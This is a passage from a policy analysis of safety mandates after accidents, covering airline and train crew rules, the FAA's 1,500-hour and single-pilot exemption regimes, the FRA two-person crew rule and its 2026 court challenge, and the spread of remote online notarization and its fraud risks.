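On December 30, 2013, an oil train hit a derailed grain train near Casselton, North Dakota, and burst into flames, but nobody died. The Eleventh Circuit recounts that a crew of more than one took "heroic actions" to stop the fire from getting out of control. Unlike Lac-Mégantic, the accident gave supporters of larger crews an example of what extra people can do after a crash. It does not show that trains with larger crews crash less often, or how much of the work one person could have done. American regulators considered both accidents when they took up a national crew rule, which they did not adopt until 2024.

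### Colgan Air and the 1,500-hour rule

On February 12, 2009, a turboprop flown by Colgan Air, a regional airline, crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. Its two qualified pilots let the aircraft get too slow, and when a device shook the control column to warn of a stall, the captain pulled the nose up instead of pushing it down. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed his response and criticized the crew's monitoring and the airline's procedures. The board found that both pilots were probably tired, but could not determine how much this affected them.

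In 2010 Congress required airline copilots to have the same class of license as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Until then a copilot could start with about 250. The rule made copilots more expensive to train and harder to find, though it did not increase the number of pilots in the cockpit.

The 1,500-hour minimum had only a weak connection with the crash. The captain had about 3,400 hours and the copilot about 2,200, so both would have met it, and the investigators had not recommended a minimum number of hours. Hours spent teaching students in small aircraft in good weather do little to prepare a pilot for a stall in an airliner. Supporters could still argue that the captain, who had joined Colgan with far fewer than 1,500 hours, might have been a better pilot if he had gained more experience first. The same law also called for better stall training and new fatigue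 rules, which were more closely related to what had gone wrong.

A pilot who flies 800 hours a year takes about a year and a half to go from 250 to 1,500 hours. If 5,000 new pilots a year each earn $40,000 a year less during that time, the cost is $300 million a year. These figures are illustrative and leave out the value of the lessons the pilots give in the meantime. To justify that cost at $14.2 million per life, the rule would have to prevent about 21 deaths a year, or a crash like Colgan's roughly every two and a half years.

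Airlines have lobbied against the rule for years, blaming it for pilot shortages and lost service to small cities. The families of the Colgan victims organized to defend it, and the pilots' union ALPA joined them. ALPA's members already had the required flight hours, so the rule didn't burden them, and they could benefit if it made pilots scarcer. The law lets the FAA accept fewer hours from military pilots and graduates of approved aviation programs, but in 2022 the agency refused Republic Airways' request to do the same for graduates of the airline's own training program. Congress kept the rule when it renewed the FAA's authority in 2024.

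Defenders of the 1,500-hour requirement also point out that no US passenger airline had another crash that killed more than one person until January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington. But the requirement took effect only in 2013, more than four years into that period, and training, fatigue rules and aircraft equipment also improved over the same period.

### Germanwings and the second person in the cockpit

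On March 24, 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The copilot locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not break in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the September 11, 2001, attacks.

Three days later the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would take their place. US airlines already did this. The practice required no extra staff because the attendants were already on board.

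The absence of a second person mattered much more clearly here than at Lac-Mégantic. An attendant could have opened the door for the captain, and the copilot might not have acted in front of a witness. However, a pilot determined to crash could overpower an attendant, or crash the plane from a low altitude, where nobody would have time to respond.

In 2016 EASA relaxed its recommendation that two people be in the cockpit at all times, letting airlines decide from their own risk assessments whether to keep the practice. The German airlines dropped it in 2017, saying it had not made flights safer and could create new risks, because the cockpit door stayed open longer and at more predictable times when an attendant took a pilot's place. Germany's pilots' union also opposed the practice. The airlines' reasoning was plausible, but attacks through the door and deliberate crashes by pilots are both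 too rare to tell from accident statistics which risk was greater.

The copilot had concealed a serious mental illness from his employer, and the French investigators focused on medical checks and support for pilots. In 2018 the EU adopted binding rules on psychological assessment and peer support. These measures could identify or help an ill pilot before a flight, whereas an attendant could intervene only during the flight.

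### When regulators chose technology

In December 2013 the engineer of a Metro-North commuter train fell asleep as it approached a sharp curve at Spuyten Duyvil in New York City. The train entered the curve at 82 mph, where the limit was 30, and four people died. He was alone in the cab, although other crew members were in the passenger cars.

The Federal Railroad Administration ordered Metro-North to change its signals so that they would automatically slow trains before such curves. Until Metro-North made the changes, it had to put a second qualified employee in the cab at those locations.

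Congress had made a similar choice in 2008, after an engineer near Los Angeles missed a red signal while texting and 25 people died. It required positive train control on many lines. In both accidents a device could prevent the exact mistake that had killed people, and it would not fall asleep or look at a phone. (The fatal Uber crash and the later Cruise crash raised the question of what to require of automated cars.)

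### Why some requirements lasted

| Accident | Would the requirement have prevented it? | Main supporters | Cost | Legal form and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lac-Mégantic | Possibly | Rail unions | Small, because most trains already had two people | Operating rule; became permanent |
| Colgan Air | Probably not | Victims' families and ALPA | Large, mostly for new pilots and regional airlines | Statute; still in force after the 2024 renewal |
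| Germanwings | Quite possibly | EASA, at first | Almost no extra wages | Recommendation; German airlines dropped it in 2017 |
| Spuyten Duyvil | Quite possibly | Federal regulators | Temporary staffing and signal changes | Emergency order; technology replaced the second person |

The requirement least connected to its accident survived the hardest lobbying because Congress had put it in a statute. To change it, the airlines had to persuade legislators to vote for something the victims' families would publicly oppose. The relatives of the Germanwings victims went to court over how Lufthansa, the parent company, had monitored the copilot's health. There was no similar campaign to keep an attendant in the cockpit.

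Cost alone does not explain the pattern, since keeping two people in the cockpit after Germanwings cost almost nothing and the 1,500-hour rule was expensive. Cost does help explain why Canada could act so quickly, since few companies had anything to lose. Four well-known accidents are too few to separate the effects of legal form, cost and lobbying, and there were good safety reasons for dropping the two-person practice. Still, the burden of proof clearly differed. An airline that wanted to hire copilots with 500 hours had to convince Congress or the FAA, while one that wanted to leave a pilot alone in the cockpit after 2016 only had to complete its own risk assessment.

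## Notaries and the end of required physical presence, 2011 to 2026

Crew rules exist mainly to prevent physical harm, but notaries are required mainly for accountability. Between 2011 and 2026, most American states kept requiring a notary but stopped requiring the signer to be in the same room.

### What a notary certifies

A state commissions notaries public to witness signatures and administer oaths. The notary's job is to make sure that the signature is authentic and that the signer knows what they are signing and is signing voluntarily, according to *Remote Electronic Notarization*, a page from NASS, the association of state officials who oversee most notaries. People usually need a notary for deeds, powers of attorney, affidavits and similar documents. In most states the notary doesn't judge whether the document is fair or true.

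Meeting in person let the notary hold the identity card, compare it with the signer's face, notice if an elderly signer seemed confused, and ask a hovering relative to leave the room. The requirement also made notaries easier to discipline, because a notary who certified the signature of someone who never appeared had plainly broken the law, while whether a notary misjudged a signer's understanding is a matter of opinion.

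### From paper to video

Around 2000, state and federal laws began to let notaries sign electronically, but many states still required the signer to be physically present. Virginia dropped that requirement in 2011, Montana in 2015, and Nevada and Texas in 2017. In those states, signers still had to appear before the notary, but a live video call now counted as an appearance.

The main push came from the mortgage industry. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *Remote Online Notarization* describes how the association and the American Land Title Association, which represents title insurers, wrote a model law in 2017 and began a campaign to pass it in every state. (A title insurer compensates a buyer or lender if the seller turns out not to own the property.) By April 2020 about 22 states had such laws, according to Mayer Brown's *Borrower Don't Lend Me a Hand* (2020), although some had not yet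 written the regulations to put them into effect.

When the pandemic kept people at home, nearly all the states without a remote notarization law allowed some form of it, according to DLA Piper's *Remote notarization is here to stay* (2021). Slides by the National Notary Association (2022) show that the states used executive orders, court orders, emergency rules and even official guidance. Some let the signer sign on paper in front of a camera. The American Land Title Association warned that these emergency measures did not necessarily include its model law's safeguards against fraud.

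By August 2021, 36 states had permanent laws on remote online notarization. By these counts, states adopted about eight such laws a year between the end of 2017 and April 2020, and ten or eleven a year afterwards. The pandemic therefore sped up a campaign that was already succeeding. As with some of the waivers in medicine and pharmacy, it also helped shift the burden of proof to opponents, who now had to show that an arrangement already in use did harm. In January 2024, an Arizona bill proposed to end remote notarization for real estate after complaints about criminals impersonating sellers. The Mortgage Bankers Association answered that most such fraud involved paper notarizations, and the bill stalled in committee after the industry lobbied against it.

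### How many states allow it

The current count of states with remote online notarization laws depends on the definition. NASS counts Washington, D.C., and 47 states. *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?* (Motto, 2026), written for the notarization platform Proof, claims 49 states but also counts only 42 whose laws are in effect. Some counts leave out Connecticut, whose law excludes real estate transactions, and Alabama, which requires the notary to sign remotely notarized documents in ink.

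These differences matter less because states generally recognize each other's notaries. Proof's on-demand notaries hold commissions in Pennsylvania, Florida, Nevada, Texas and Virginia and serve customers across the country, so Proof can choose which states' rules its notaries follow. Virginia's rules on checking identity were looser than most states'. In January 2024 the Mortgage Bankers Association welcomed a bill to bring them up to the standard of other states.

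California shows that a reluctant state can do little alone to keep out remote notarization. Its governor signed a remote notarization law in September 2023, but California's own notaries may have to wait until January 1, 2030, while the state builds the necessary technology. Californians can already use remote notaries from other states, so the delay has only kept local notaries from working remotely. A 2026 bill would require platforms to register with the state each year. It was awaiting a vote by the full state Senate in June, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026).

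The SECURE Notarization Act, a bill in Congress, would let every notary in the country work remotely and require all states and federal courts to recognize those notarizations. The House passed it in July 2022, according to *House Approves Remote Notary Bill* (2022), a notice from the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), and NAHB reported a second vote in February 2023. Neither version became law. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in both chambers in spring 2025, and it was still in committee on July 1, 2026.

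In March 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14393 directed the federal housing agencies to consider standard rules for accepting remote notarizations. The agencies would have to write regulations before anything changed, according to the National Notary Association's *U.S. Executive Order 14393* (2026).

### How a remote session works

MISMO's *Remote Online Notarization (RON) Standards*, from the mortgage industry's standards body, cover most of the procedure. A typical session has five steps:

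1. The signer photographs a driver's license or passport, and software examines the image for signs of forgery.
2. The signer answers questions drawn from their credit history, such as which bank issued an old car loan.
3. The signer and the notary meet on live video. The notary compares the face with the document and judges whether the signer understands the transaction and is acting willingly.
4. The signer signs electronically, and the notary attaches an electronic seal and a digital certificate. Software computes a code from the contents of the file and signs it with the notary's private key, so if anyone later changes a word, the code no longer matches.
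5. The platform stores the video and a log of every action, often for five to ten years, according to WeSignature's *Remote Online Notarization (RON) Guide for US Businesses in 2026* (2026).

The questions are better at stopping strangers than people who know the signer. If a signer must answer at least four of five questions correctly, and each has five possible answers, someone guessing at random would pass about once in 150 attempts. A thief with a stolen credit file, or a son who pays his mother's bills, might pass almost every time. In March 2026 Michigan let platforms replace the questions with an automatic comparison of the signer's live face, or another biometric sample, with the identity document. The Michigan Notary Association's *Michigan Advances Secure Remote Notarization with the Approval of Biometric Identity Verification* (2026) describes the new standards.

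Together these checks probably produce more evidence of identity than a notary in an office collects, but they do much less to show that the signer is willing. A camera shows the signer's face but not a relative standing behind the laptop, and database checks cannot detect threats against her.

The recording partly makes up for this. In a dispute over an in-person signing, a court may have only the notary's memory and perhaps a line in a journal. Utah's general requirement that newly commissioned notaries keep a journal took effect only in May 2026, under the Utah Legislature's *Notary Amendments* (2026). A video lets a judge see how the signer behaved and whether the notary asked sensible questions. But it helps only if the victim discovers the fraud and goes to court while the platform still has the file, so the switch from presence to recordings did more for accountability than for prevention.

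### Who gains and who objects

Video saves the expense of getting people together, which is larger than the notary's legal fee. A 2026 Connecticut law raised the maximum fee from $5 to $10, and a New York bill would raise some fees from $2 to $5. Suppose a notary earns $300 for a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If each signing takes 30 minutes plus an hour of driving, the notary can do five a day, at a labor cost of $60 each. By video, the same notary can do fifteen, at $20 each.

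Lenders also hope to close loans sooner, and borrowers don't have to take time off work. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the executive order predicts lower lending costs and faster home purchases but gives no figures. Demand is substantial, with the platform NotaryCam (2026) reporting more than 238,000 notarizations in 2025.

If each remote signing saves an illustrative $40 and each fraudulent sale causes a $300,000 loss, one extra fraud in every 7,500 signings would cancel the benefit. Title insurers pay for some of these losses, so their support for remote signing suggests they did not expect a large increase in fraud. However, they also profit from remote signing. One of them, Stewart, owns NotaryCam.

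The California League of Independent Notaries opposed the federal bill, and the state of California had been the most vocal opponent of an earlier version in 2020, according to DocMagic (2021), a mortgage software company. The league argued that Congress would take over a matter that belonged to the states. Trade groups disputed this claim in National Mortgage News. The league's members also stood to lose work to national platforms. NASS takes no position on remote notarization, but in 2020 it reaffirmed that state authorities alone should set the standards for new forms of notarization.

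In civil-law countries such as France, notaries are lawyers who draft documents and advise the parties, so a notarized document has greater legal weight there. Louisiana inherited part of this tradition. Its remote notarization law still does not cover "authentic acts", which people sign before a notary and two witnesses. In *SCR35* (2026), the Louisiana Legislature asked the state's law institute to study whether to include them.

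### Is there more fraud?

There are no reliable fraud rates for remote and in-person notarization, and both sides argue from impressions. Elise Kessler, a New York real estate lawyer, contacted the claims departments of several title companies and heard that fraud in remote closings was increasing. She told Sexton (2026), in *Remote closings are increasing, but fraud risks are following close behind*, that she would never notarize a signature over video. But she was just as worried about lenders who pay someone $50 to collect signatures at a borrower's home. That notary meets the signer in person but may barely look at the identity card and has no connection with the lawyer or title company.

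Remote notarization isn't necessarily safer even if, as the Mortgage Bankers Association claims, most seller fraud involves paper. The association doesn't give the percentage of notarizations or of fraud that involves paper. If paper accounted for 90 percent of notarizations and 80 percent of fraud, the fraud rate would still be more than twice as high for remote notarizations.

A study should be able to determine whether remote notarization has a higher fraud rate than in-person notarization. If one in-person notarization in 10,000 were fraudulent and two remote ones in 10,000 were, a study with the usual statistical standards would need about 235,000 of each kind, roughly what NotaryCam handles in a year. Insurers would have to record how each fraudulent document was notarized and allow for frauds that surface years later. Even then, the comparison would partly reflect which method criminals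 prefer, and if states banned remote notarization of deeds, some thieves would go back to forging paper seals.

Brian Maughan, an executive at the title insurer Fidelity National Financial, described both kinds of fraud in Inman's *How deepfakes and deed fraud crash real estate deals* (2026). In his composite of several recent cases, two people joined a notarization call with identity documents that had passed the automated checks. They knew the property and had a convincing story. Then one of them stood up and the image distorted. When an employee asked them to remove their glasses and put their hands in front of their faces, the picture kept breaking up because software was generating the faces.

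In the other case, someone forged a local notary's seal and signature on a deed and recorded it. Nobody noticed until the property came up for a legitimate sale and title company staff who knew the notary phoned her. The forger used no video and bypassed the notary altogether, so a rule requiring physical presence could not have stopped the fraud.

Maughan said that fraud affected a very small percentage of about four million home sales a year. His company has an interest in advertising its expertise. His examples show that a person can still catch deepfakes that the automated checks miss, at least while the fakes are imperfect, but not how many got through.

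### The notary's remaining judgment

Alabama's legislature responded to deed fraud by giving remote notaries more to judge. Since October 1, 2026, they must decide whether a signer seems competent and willing, and must refuse if the signer's image appears artificially generated. The signer must also be in the United States. A notary who meets the signer in person may refuse a suspicious transaction but doesn't have to. The National Notary Association's *AL Senate Bill 292* (2026) criticizes this inconsistency. According to its title, the law also prohibits remote notarization of deeds for certain transactions.

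A duty to spot artificial faces will become harder to fulfill as the fakes improve, so companies are selling software to help. Secured Signing (2026) announced a tool that compares the signer's face with the identity check throughout the call and warns the notary if the signer fails a deepfake test. The notary still decides whether to remove the signer. The company gave no error rates. If, for example, one caller in 10,000 were a deepfake and the software wrongly flagged 1 percent of real people, notaries would see about a hundred false warnings for every correct one and might learn to ignore them.

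A 2026 Kansas bill would have kept notaries but required them all to use a biometric anti-fraud system. Utah came closer to doing without notaries. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Electronic Records Amendments* (2026) let counties accept digitally authenticated records as an alternative to notarized documents, with the same legal effect. The sponsor told a Senate committee that the proposal would replace the remote notarization process, according to UASD's *Senate Judiciary Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice Committee Report* (2026). The bill that the Legislature passed still let counties accept these records once the State Archives approved the process, but its official summary no longer called them an alternative to notarized ones.

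Digital authentication can confirm who signed a file and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the signer understood it or signed under threat. Utah's original proposal would have made that judgment unnecessary for some records instead of automating it. States have already done this for some routine papers. In 2026 Maryland stopped requiring a notarized bill of sale for certain used cars, and Oklahoma exempted many electronic vehicle records from notarization. This seems reasonable, since much less is at stake in selling a used car than in selling a house.

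Meanwhile, Virginia has tightened its rules for notaries who work in person. Since July 2026 they have had to keep a record of each paper notarization for at least five years, and they can no longer identify a signer simply by knowing them.

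## The United States two-person train crew rule, 2016 to 2026

American freight railroads had no federal minimum crew size in 2016. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person rule that year, withdrew it in 2019 and adopted a different version in 2024. Each decision depended mainly on who had the burden of proof and what they had to prove.

### The 2016 proposal and the 2019 withdrawal

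A month after the Lac-Mégantic disaster of July 2013, the agency asked an advisory committee to review whether crew staffing affected safety. The committee's working group had not agreed on any recommendations by its April 2014 deadline, and in March 2016 the agency proposed its own rule. The agency would have required two-person crews on most trains, with exceptions for operations it considered low-risk and for most railroads that had run one-person trains since before 2015.

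The agency admitted that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe, according to the Eleventh Circuit's ruling. It relied on Lac-Mégantic, the Casselton oil train fire and six research reports. The reports discussed how engineers and conductors think and work as a team, how tired they get, and how new technology can add to the conductor's mental workload. None showed that trains with two-person crews had fewer accidents.

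In May 2019, during the first Trump administration, the agency withdrew the proposal. It said its accident data did "not establish that one-person operations are less safe", and called the link between crew size and the two accidents "tangential at best". It now thought one person following a well-planned protocol could have organized the same response at Casselton. It added that a crew rule would hold back automation. It also suggested that one-person crews had possibly helped improve the railroads' safety record, though this had no better statistical support than the earlier, opposite claim.

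### State crew laws and the Ninth Circuit

The agency also said that its withdrawal overrode state laws setting minimum crew sizes. Lawyers call this negative preemption, in which a federal decision that no rule is needed also prevents states from making one. Unions had already won such laws in some states, and the withdrawal threatened them.

The rail union SMART-TD challenged the withdrawal, and in 2021 the Ninth Circuit appeals court vacated it. The judges accepted that the agency could drop its own proposal. But by blocking state laws, it had in effect adopted a nationwide one-person rule, which nobody could have expected from a proposal to require two people. The agency had also failed to address safety concerns in the public comments, and had given no safety or economic reason for overriding the states. The judges held that missing data could not support such a rule. The distinction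 between dropping the proposal and blocking state laws was sensible, because not knowing whether a requirement helps is a reason not to impose it, but a much weaker reason to forbid others to try it.

By contrast, the agency expected the 2024 rule's two-person minimum to replace state crew laws. Sixteen states still filed a brief in the Eleventh Circuit supporting the rule. The agency admitted that it had little information on how state crew laws had affected safety. Comparing states would probably have shown little, because nearly all large freight trains carried two people whether or not a state required it.

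### How the 2024 rule works

The agency published a new proposal in July 2022 and received about 13,500 comments. More than 98.5 percent were in favor, which may reflect how well the unions had organized their members. Reuters' *Les compagnies ferroviaires américaines de fret voient leur recours rejeté*, a French version of its report on the 2026 ruling, mentions the unions' fight to keep crew levels and the attention to rail safety after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. The derailment added to the pressure for a rule that the agency had already proposed.

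The final rule made several concessions to the railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration's (2022) original proposal would have required railroads to petition to keep even established one-person trains, and would have barred all one-person trains from carrying the most dangerous materials. The final rule dropped both provisions. But it made the test for special approval clearer and probably stricter, by replacing "consistent with railroad safety" with "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew.

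| Operation | What the railroad must do to use one person |
|---|---|
| Large (Class I) railroad, any freight | Obtain special approval first |
| Smaller railroad, no listed hazardous materials | Notify the agency and adopt safeguards |
| Smaller railroad that had carried listed hazardous materials with one person for two years before June 10, 2024 | Notify the agency and adopt safeguards |
| Smaller railroad that wants to start carrying them with one person | Obtain special approval first |
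| Certain tourist and passenger trains, and trains run by remote control | Nothing, because the rule exempts them |

Where the rule requires two people, the second must travel with the train and be able to communicate directly with the engineer, but doesn't have to be in the cab. Small railroads that use the notice procedure must have rules for keeping in touch with the lone crew member and for responding to accidents or blocked crossings, and these measures must be as safe as having a second person. Unlike large railroads, they can start one-person operations without waiting for the Federal Railroad Administration to agree. Its regulation required railroads that wanted to keep established one-person trains to give notice by September 6, 2024, and fit alerters by June 9, 2026.

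Special approval has five steps:

1. The railroad submits a petition covering 15 topics, including the route, the type of track, the maximum speed and tonnage, and how long one person will work alone.
2. It attaches a risk assessment, which gives the risk from each hazard before and after the planned safeguards.
3. The agency publishes the petition for comment and may hold a hearing.
4. The agency grants the petition if it finds the plan as safe as a two-person crew or safer, and it can attach conditions.
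5. A railroad that wins approval reports its safety data every year.

The comparison can be demanding even without accident statistics. Suppose removing the conductor would raise the expected accident losses on a line from $80,000 to $110,000 a year. The railroad would then need safeguards that reduce those losses by at least $30,000 a year. If the line already has positive train control, the railroad can't count it toward that reduction, because a two-person train would have it too.

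The rule also affects driverless trains. Existing federal regulations did not explicitly require a human on board, but the Federal Railroad Administration had written them assuming that a person would operate the train, according to its *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*.

### The agency's evidence

The agency first argued that railroads were already changing in ways that called for caution. It cited the 41 percent rise in the rate of human-factor accidents and noted that freight trains had grown to nearly three miles long. Main-line accidents caused by how people assembled or handled trains rose from 28 in 2013 to between 36 and 77 a year from 2018 to 2022. Longer trains may explain part of this increase, because they are harder to brake evenly. But these figures, like the overall rate, come mostly from trains with two people on board.

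The agency also said that a lone crew member could not secure a train with hand brakes without breaking the rules on testing them. It was concerned with checking that the hand brakes would hold the train once the air brakes were off, so its claim is consistent with the Canadian finding that one person could have set enough hand brakes at Lac-Mégantic. But a railroad could propose another way to test the hand brakes, and the special approval process exists to judge such proposals.

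Another reason for caution was that railroads had only recently finished installing positive train control where Congress required it, and the system still had outages and malfunctions. A second crew member is a useful backup while a new system has faults, but this argument will weaken if the system becomes more reliable.

The research on teamwork and the first-hand accounts from train crews are better evidence that a conductor is useful, but they do not show how often a conductor prevents an accident. The agency would need to know that to compare a conductor with a cheaper safeguard. It did not put a dollar value on the rule's safety benefits.

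### The railroads' case

The railroads mainly complained that the agency was regulating without comparative data. They pointed out that in 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that accident reports record how many crew members were in the controlling cab. The agency's form recorded only how many were on the train. Several commenters wanted the agency to collect better data before it made a rule.

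Better forms would help investigators, but they could not have settled this dispute. The large railroads ran all their main-line trains with at least two crew members, so those lines had no one-person trains for comparison. The small railroads did run one-person trains, but mostly on simpler routes. Waiting for data would in practice have meant letting the large railroads reduce their crews first.

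The large railroads also cited train operations in other countries. These show that one person can run a freight train, but not that one person can run a three-mile American train as safely as two can. The railroads also proposed having some conductors work from the ground. If a car breaks down at the back of a three-mile train, a conductor walking from the locomotive at 3 mph takes an hour to reach it, while one in a truck might arrive in minutes if there is a road nearby. But a conductor on the ground would be worse at catching the engineer's mistakes and helping if the engineer falls ill. For a large railroad, the change might be better or worse overall, depending on the route and the equipment.

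Railroads have long argued that crew size should be set through collective bargaining. Bargaining works well for deciding who gets the savings, as it did when airlines removed the third pilot. But it doesn't include the people who live beside the track, who bear much of the risk from hazardous cargo.

The Association of American Railroads also submitted a study warning that automation could give trucks a labor-cost advantage over trains. If a crew rule pushed freight onto the roads, extra truck accidents could offset some of the rule's safety benefit. The study assumed that every train would need two people, which the rule does not require.

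### The Eleventh Circuit's decision

On August 11, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule two to one. The large railroads had argued that Congress allowed safety rules only "as necessary", so the agency had to show that a rule was essential before issuing it. They relied on a 1980 case in which four Supreme Court justices said that the government must find a significant risk before limiting benzene, a carcinogen, in workplaces. Judge Rosenbaum wrote for the majority that "as necessary" left the agency to decide when to act. She noted that Congress had told the agency to treat safety as its highest priority, and that the agency had found this rule necessary.

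The judges disagreed about the agency's reversal since 2019. An agency that changes an existing policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, and it must explain itself in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact. The majority held that this doctrine did not apply because the Ninth Circuit had vacated the 2019 decision, leaving no policy to change. It added that the agency had explained itself well enough anyway, by reassessing research it had undervalued and pointing to longer trains, more human-factor accidents and unproven technology.

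Judge Branch replied in dissent that the agency itself had said it was changing its position. She also showed that much of its supposedly new evidence was old. The study it cited on train length came out in the same month as the 2019 withdrawal and used data from 2008 to 2017. Its source on new technology was a 2009 report that the agency had considered and found insufficient in 2019.

Branch was right about the age of the evidence, and the majority's claim that there was no policy to change is hard to reconcile with the agency's own account. The majority's second reason was stronger. Courts ask only whether an agency's judgment was reasonable, and an agency can reasonably reweigh old research after another court has criticized it for ignoring the concerns in that research. The same deference could protect a future administration that reweighed the evidence and repealed the rule, as long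 as it addressed the safety concerns and did not block state laws without good reason.

The court also ruled against the small railroads, which had objected to alerters on slow trains because earlier rules required them only on locomotives that ran faster than 25 mph. It accepted that a slow train with nobody else to stop it could still do great damage.

### The missing labor costs

The agency estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mostly for alerters, notices, petitions and reports. In 2016, its highest estimate for the earlier proposal was $27.7 million. The railroads blamed most of the drop on the agency's decision to leave out wages they could have saved with smaller crews. The majority found that the 2016 estimate included only $2.01 million in net labor costs, less than a tenth of the drop.

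That answers the railroads' claim about the drop, but it also shows how small the 2016 labor estimate was. At an illustrative $400 a trip for the second crew member, the estimate would cover about two trips a day over ten years, so the agency cannot have assumed that large railroads would otherwise switch many trains to one-person crews. If they had wanted to switch 1,000 trains a day, keeping the second crew member would cost them $146 million a year, and the rule would have to prevent losses equal to about ten deaths a year on those trains to justify that cost.

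The agency argued that a railroad can avoid this cost by proving that its one-person trains are safe. Branch answered that the railroad must keep paying the second person while it waits for a decision, and indefinitely if it can't prove safety. At the hearing, the agency's lawyer had conceded that the agency expected two people to remain the general rule. Branch had the better argument. A railroad may fail the test because its plan is dangerous or because nobody has enough data to tell, and in the second case the public may get no benefit from the second person's wages. The agency could have given a range of labor costs and still decided that the precaution was worth it.

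### Requests for one-person trains

The second Trump administration defended the rule while cutting regulations elsewhere. In June 2025 the agency had 57 deregulatory efforts under way (Progressive Railroading, *Deregulation, streamlining NEPA, grant reform among FRA's priorities, deputy administrator says*, 2025), but the government and the railroads were still on opposite sides over the crew rule in July 2026 (Chiem, *Railroads, Feds Spar Over Train Crew Size Rule In 11th Circ*, 2026). After the ruling, railroad groups asked the full Eleventh Circuit to rehear the case (Curley, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*, September 25, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the request yet.

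The Federal Railroad Administration has been slow to act on petitions for special approval of one-person crews. First Coast Railroad asked on May 8, 2025, to start one-person trains on two lines. The agency invited comments more than eleven months later, on April 14, 2026, although it says it normally decides within 120 days (*Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations*, 2026). Georgia Central Railway filed a similar petition in November 2025 for its Macon and Savannah lines, according to PolicyRisk's *Georgia Trains Seek Solo Operator Approval from Feds*. Neither railroad appears to have received a decision.

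Under the Federal Railroad Administration's procedure, a petition stays pending if the agency has not decided it after 120 days. Delay therefore has the same effect as refusal for a new one-person operation, but it can have the effect of approval for one that began before June 10, 2024. *Special approval petition requirements for train operations* lets the railroad continue such an operation while it waits, provided it has notified the agency.

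Georgia Central's plan resembles the ground-based arrangement that the large railroads favored. A conductor would stay near the train but not ride on it, and would protect road crossings and deal with switches set the wrong way. The locomotive would have an alerter, and the trains would carry no hazardous materials. The rule's notice procedure normally covers such trains on a small railroad, so it is unclear why the company sought special approval.

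The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, opposed the plan in its letter *Petitions for Special Approval of One-Person Train Crew Operations* (2026). It asked what the railroad would save if the conductor had to stay nearby anyway, which is a fair question about the business case, but the legal test concerns only safety. Its other objections were about safety. An alerter cannot give first aid or call for help, and a one-person train could still collide with another train carrying hazardous materials on the same line. Georgia Central's conductor could address the first of these by reaching the locomotive quickly. The response time would depend on the roads beside the track, which the agency could examine mile by mile before deciding.

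## Exemptions, equivalent-safety findings and single-pilot flight, 2017 to 2026

For decades, aviation regulators have granted exemptions similar to the special approval that a large railroad needs to run one-person trains. Few people outside the industry notice them. If a regulator keeps granting and renewing exemptions from a mandate, many of the operators it covers can legally ignore it even though it remains in the rulebook.

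### The legal tests

American transport law offers several such routes. Their tests sound alike but differ in what the applicant has to prove.

| Permission | Who applies | What the applicant must show | How long it lasts | Whether the public can comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation exemption | Anyone the rule affects, or a company on behalf of its pilots | That it is in the public interest, and either does not reduce safety or is at least as safe as the rule | A fixed term, usually renewable | Usually, after the FAA publishes a summary |
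| Equivalent-safety finding in aircraft certification | The manufacturer, or a company modifying the aircraft | That other features make up for not meeting a design requirement literally | As long as the design approval | Normally not |
| Railroad waiver | The railroad | That it is in the public interest and consistent with railroad safety | Usually up to five years, renewable | Yes, and the agency may hold a hearing |
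| Motor-carrier exemption | A trucking or bus company, or a group acting for several | That it would likely be at least as safe as following the rule | Up to five years, renewable | Yes |

The railroad waiver has the loosest test, because a plan can be consistent with railroad safety without being as safe as the rule it replaces. The motor-carrier test is based on a prediction, so a company can pass it without an accident record of its own. Renewals can make a temporary permission last for decades. In March 2026, for example, the FAA extended a long-standing exemption for small-aircraft operators until March 2028, according to NBAA (2026), the business aviation trade group that holds it.

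A manufacturer that wants a smaller crew may not need an exemption or an equivalent-safety finding. Since 1965 it has had to show only that its proposed crew can handle the workload, as with the DC-9-80. The manufacturer of a new single-pilot jet would therefore have to show that one pilot was enough, while the owner of an old two-pilot jet who wanted to fly it alone would have to show that one pilot was as safe as two. A separate operating rule requires airlines to use at least two pilots, whatever the aircraft's certificate allows.

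### Two-pilot jets with one pilot

The Cessna Citation 500 series is a line of small twin-engine business jets. Cessna certified some versions under Part 23, the FAA's rules for smaller aircraft, and an owner could fly these alone if the jet carried certain extra equipment. It certified others under Part 25, the rules for transport aircraft, with a minimum crew of two. These weighed more than 12,500 pounds, and a separate operating rule also required a second pilot above that weight.

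In 1984 the FAA gave Cessna the first exemption that let one pilot fly the Part 25 versions of the Citation, according to the agency's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026). When commenters raised safety concerns, the FAA answered that no data specifically showed that one pilot in a Part 23 Citation was less safe than two in a Part 25 Citation. The lack of data thus helped Cessna, although the law puts the burden of proof on the applicant. The FAA also said that the exemption would save operators money, give them more flexibility and produce data that might help the agency decide whether to change the general rule. More than forty years later, the general rule still required two pilots and the FAA was still granting exemptions from it.

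The FAA later gave exemptions to training companies as well, although the pilots they trained were the ones who needed them. A company trained a pilot to fly the jet alone, tested him and signed an endorsement in his logbook. The pilot then flew his own or a client's aircraft without the company's involvement.

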